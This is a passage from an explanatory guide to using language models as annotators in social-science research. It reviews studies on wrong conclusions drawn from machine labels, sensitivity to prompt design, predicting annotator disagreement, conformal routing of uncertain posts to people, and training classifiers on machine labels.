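The least accurate annotator came closest to the truth, and Yang and Wang found comparable effects in real data. They had eight language models rescore pupils' essays that people had scored in a trial of a literacy programme. The human scores gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. Scores from the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.73, but those from Gemma-3-27B, with a correlation of 0.65, gave an effect closer to the original. In a second reanalysis, which used data from Russian state television, labels from some models reversed the original finding about how the news credited and blamed officials.

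In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such reversals and other wrong conclusions occur. They used 18 models to repeat 37 annotation tasks from published studies and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. A conclusion counted as wrong if a difference was significant with the machine labels but not with the human labels, or the reverse, or if it was significant with both but in opposite directions. The risk of a wrong conclusion averaged about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest.

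Random conclusions would be wrong about 62% of the time on the same measure, so those rates are further from guessing than they look. The measure is also strict, because it counts a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 as a wrong conclusion. The error rate approached 70% when the human result was near the threshold. Errors also occurred when the human result was clear, and one task had a 16% risk of a wrong conclusion even though the labels reached an F1 of 96%. The study didn't include R1, and it limited answers to 20 tokens, so none of the models could reason at length before answering.

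With 100 human labels and no machine labels, the rate of false discoveries was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and machine labels without correction. Correction methods related to prediction-powered inference also reduced false discoveries, but they raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. The table of intervals above suggests why. Uncorrected labels give an interval of ± 0.9 points, which makes almost any difference look significant, whether or not it is real. A correction widens the interval to reflect the actual uncertainty, so many real differences no longer look significant.

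### Conclusions that depend on the setup

A researcher who wants a particular result can also look for a setup that produces it. Baumann and colleagues could choose a model and prompt that made a non-existent difference appear statistically significant in 94% of cases, and one that reversed the direction of a real difference in 68%. They recommend registering the model and prompt before labelling and reporting every combination tried. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of studies that use language models, found inconsistent reporting of model choice and sampling settings.

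Honest researchers face the same uncertainty when several setups seem equally reasonable. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models, none of them from DeepSeek, label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions fixed but varied whether the model judged offensive language and hate speech together, whether it received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it also had to state its confidence. They ran each of the 12 resulting designs three times.

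| Comparison | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| Same model and design, repeated runs | 0.91 |
| Same model, different designs | 0.76 |
| Model and human majority | 0.54 |

The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and task design. For offensive language, sampling error alone would give an interval of ± 1.5 points, but including the choice of model and design widened it to ± 12.8. The wider interval is partly a worst case, because it treats all seven models as equally good choices, and checking them against a gold set would rule some out. Human annotators' rates also varied with the design, with a standard deviation of about 3 points across five versions of the task using the same tweets, compared with almost 6 across designs for the models.

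Changing a prompt's wording can change the labels without much affecting the correlations between ratings. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that equivalent prompts changed the labels, mainly on tasks that call for interpretation. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) describes a test in which 100 very different wordings hardly affected the correlations between ratings. These findings are compatible because if one wording makes a model rate every post two points more harshly, the ratings still correlate perfectly, but many more posts are labelled "wrong". A change of prompt may therefore have little effect on a study that ranks posts but invalidate one that reports a percentage.

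Testing this on the gold set takes little work. A researcher can label the 400 posts with each combination of two models and three defensible prompts, correct the six resulting rates, and check whether they lead to the same conclusion.

### Predicting disagreement

So far, each gold post has had one settled label. When the target is a population's opinion, a model has to predict the share of people who hold each view. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* tested this with full R1 and its distilled models from 8 to 70 billion parameters. It compared them with instruct models from the same families, such as DeepSeek-V3 for R1, with and without a request to reason step by step.

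The models worked on five datasets covering three tasks: recognising hate speech, recognising emotions (positive, negative and ambiguous) and judging which of two chatbot responses people would find more helpful. Each text had labels from several annotators. The researchers used two measures:

- Distributional alignment is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares. If 71% of dog owners object and the model predicts 50%, the gap is 0.21. Lower is better.
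- Variance correlation measures whether the model predicts more disagreement on the texts where people disagreed more. A share p has a variance of p × (1 − p), which peaks at an even split.

They need each other. A model that predicts 29% instead of 71% gets the amount of disagreement exactly right and the majority wrong.

This table gives the average gap on texts where a third to a half of the annotators held the minority view, with no worked examples in the prompt:

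| Models | Helpfulness | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, no reasoning | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Instruct, asked to reason | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| R1 and distilled models | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Instruct models that were asked to reason did best on all five datasets. The researchers conclude that training with verifiable rewards, as R1 was, makes models worse at predicting disagreement. The averages support a narrower claim, because the R1 family did worse than instruct models that reasoned but better than those that didn't on four of the five datasets. With worked examples in the prompt, it did worse than both kinds of instruct model on four of the five.

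None of the averages is good in absolute terms. On texts chosen for their split votes, a program that always answered 50% would never be off by more than 0.17. On a random sample of texts, on which people mostly agreed, the R1 family did about as well as the instruct models. Making the reasoning models think longer didn't reliably help.

Training a model to match single answers could lose minority views. Suppose 60% of annotators call a text hateful, and the answer key records the label of one annotator chosen at random. A model that always answers "hateful" has a 60% chance of matching the key. A model that answers "hateful" 60% of the time and "not hateful" 40% of the time has a 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% chance. Rewarding matches with the key therefore favours the model that never expresses the minority view. On the checkable questions that R1 trained on, by contrast, a minority answer is usually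 just a mistake.

The researchers also read 40 texts on which R1 and V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's responses focused on the annotation guideline and assumed that everyone would apply it the same way, while V3's discussed how people from different backgrounds might react. This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. The distilled models could only have learned this pattern by imitating R1's outputs.

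For opinion labels, the most useful result is that the models predicted disagreement much better when they stated a percentage directly than when the researchers sampled ten answers and counted them. Stating a percentage gave the smaller gap in 92.5% of comparisons on random texts, though sampling was better for predicting the majority label. So the prompt for the dog-walker should ask what percentage of dog owners would call the conduct wrong, and the researcher should check the answers with a survey on a few hundred posts. Small models fine-tuned on thousands of human labels beat the language models on most datasets, so a researcher who already has that many labels may not need R1.

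### Sending uncertain posts to people

If R1's errors are concentrated in posts where its draws often disagree, people can correct many of them by labelling only those posts. The gold set shows whether this works. Suppose that on 80 of the 400 gold posts, fewer than 80% of R1's draws give the same label, and that these posts include 32 of R1's 56 errors. Having people label such posts would cut the error rate from 14% to 6%, if the people make no errors. Having them label a random fifth of the posts instead would only cut it to about 11%.

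Some methods choose the cutoff in a way that guarantees a limit on the error rate, with a chosen probability. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) uses a small number of expert labels to find an uncertainty cutoff. Experts label everything above it and the model labels the rest. As *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) explains, the error rate of the combined dataset then stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%, with that probability. If the model's uncertainty is a poor predictor of its errors, the guarantee still holds, but the experts have to label far more posts.

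Conformal prediction instead guarantees that, for at least 90% of new posts from the same source, the set of labels kept will include the one annotators would have chosen. For each gold post, the researcher calculates a score, which is one minus the share of R1's draws that gave the human label. If 3 of 12 draws gave it, the score is 0.75. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 361st of the 400 scores, sorted from lowest to highest. For a new post, the researcher scores each label the same way and keeps every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.75, a post with a 9 to 3 split keeps both labels and goes to a person, while one with a 10 to 2 split keeps only the majority label. The 90% is an average, so coverage may be lower for contested posts or for some groups of writers.

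Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, used conformal scores to study four small Qwen and Llama instruct models on posts about hate speech, violence and similar subjects. All the models were less certain where annotators disagreed more, which is encouraging for routing uncertain posts to human annotators. But when a prediction matched no annotator's label, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. Most of the datasets had only five or six annotators per post, so another annotator might have agreed with the model in some cases. A rule that accepts confident labels would still let such predictions through.

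Asking a model to state its confidence has drawbacks too. Reiter and colleagues found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would repeat its own label better than it predicted whether people would agree with that label. Asking for confidence also changed the labels, raising the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points. Showing the same tweets six at a time lowered stated confidence by 6.6 points on average.

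People should therefore also check some of the posts on which R1 seems sure. Suppose R1 seems unsure about 2,000 of 10,000 posts and sure about the other 8,000. Annotators could label 400 posts from the first group and 200 from the second, chosen at random within each group. In the estimate of the overall error rate, each of the 400 then counts as five posts and each of the 200 as forty. If nobody checks any of the 8,000, no statistical method can recover the errors among them.

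### Training another model on the labels

A common use for 10,000 machine labels is to train a smaller, cheaper classifier. Random errors in the labels do limited harm, because nothing in the text predicts them and they partly cancel out. But consistent errors don't cancel out. If R1 treats silence as deception, the classifier will be trained on hundreds of posts labeled "deception" because somebody kept quiet, and it will learn that rule as readily as the correct ones.

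Researchers normally test the new model on labelled data they set aside. If those labels also come from R1, the test can hide R1's mistakes, because a model that copies R1 perfectly will score 100% even though it is right on only 86% of the gold posts. The final test has to use gold labels that nobody used in training or prompt development.

Correcting the total doesn't repair training data, because it doesn't show which labels are wrong. A better fix is to find a pattern in the 56 disagreements, rewrite the instruction that causes it, relabel the posts and test the new labels on fresh gold posts. If the errors have no clear pattern, human labels can replace R1's for the uncertain posts.

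Training on one label per post also discards disagreement. A post that 60% of annotators call wrong gets the same training label as one that all of them call wrong. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* avoided this by fine-tuning its small models to predict the share of annotators who chose a label. That requires several human labels per post, since R1's own votes mostly measure R1's consistency.
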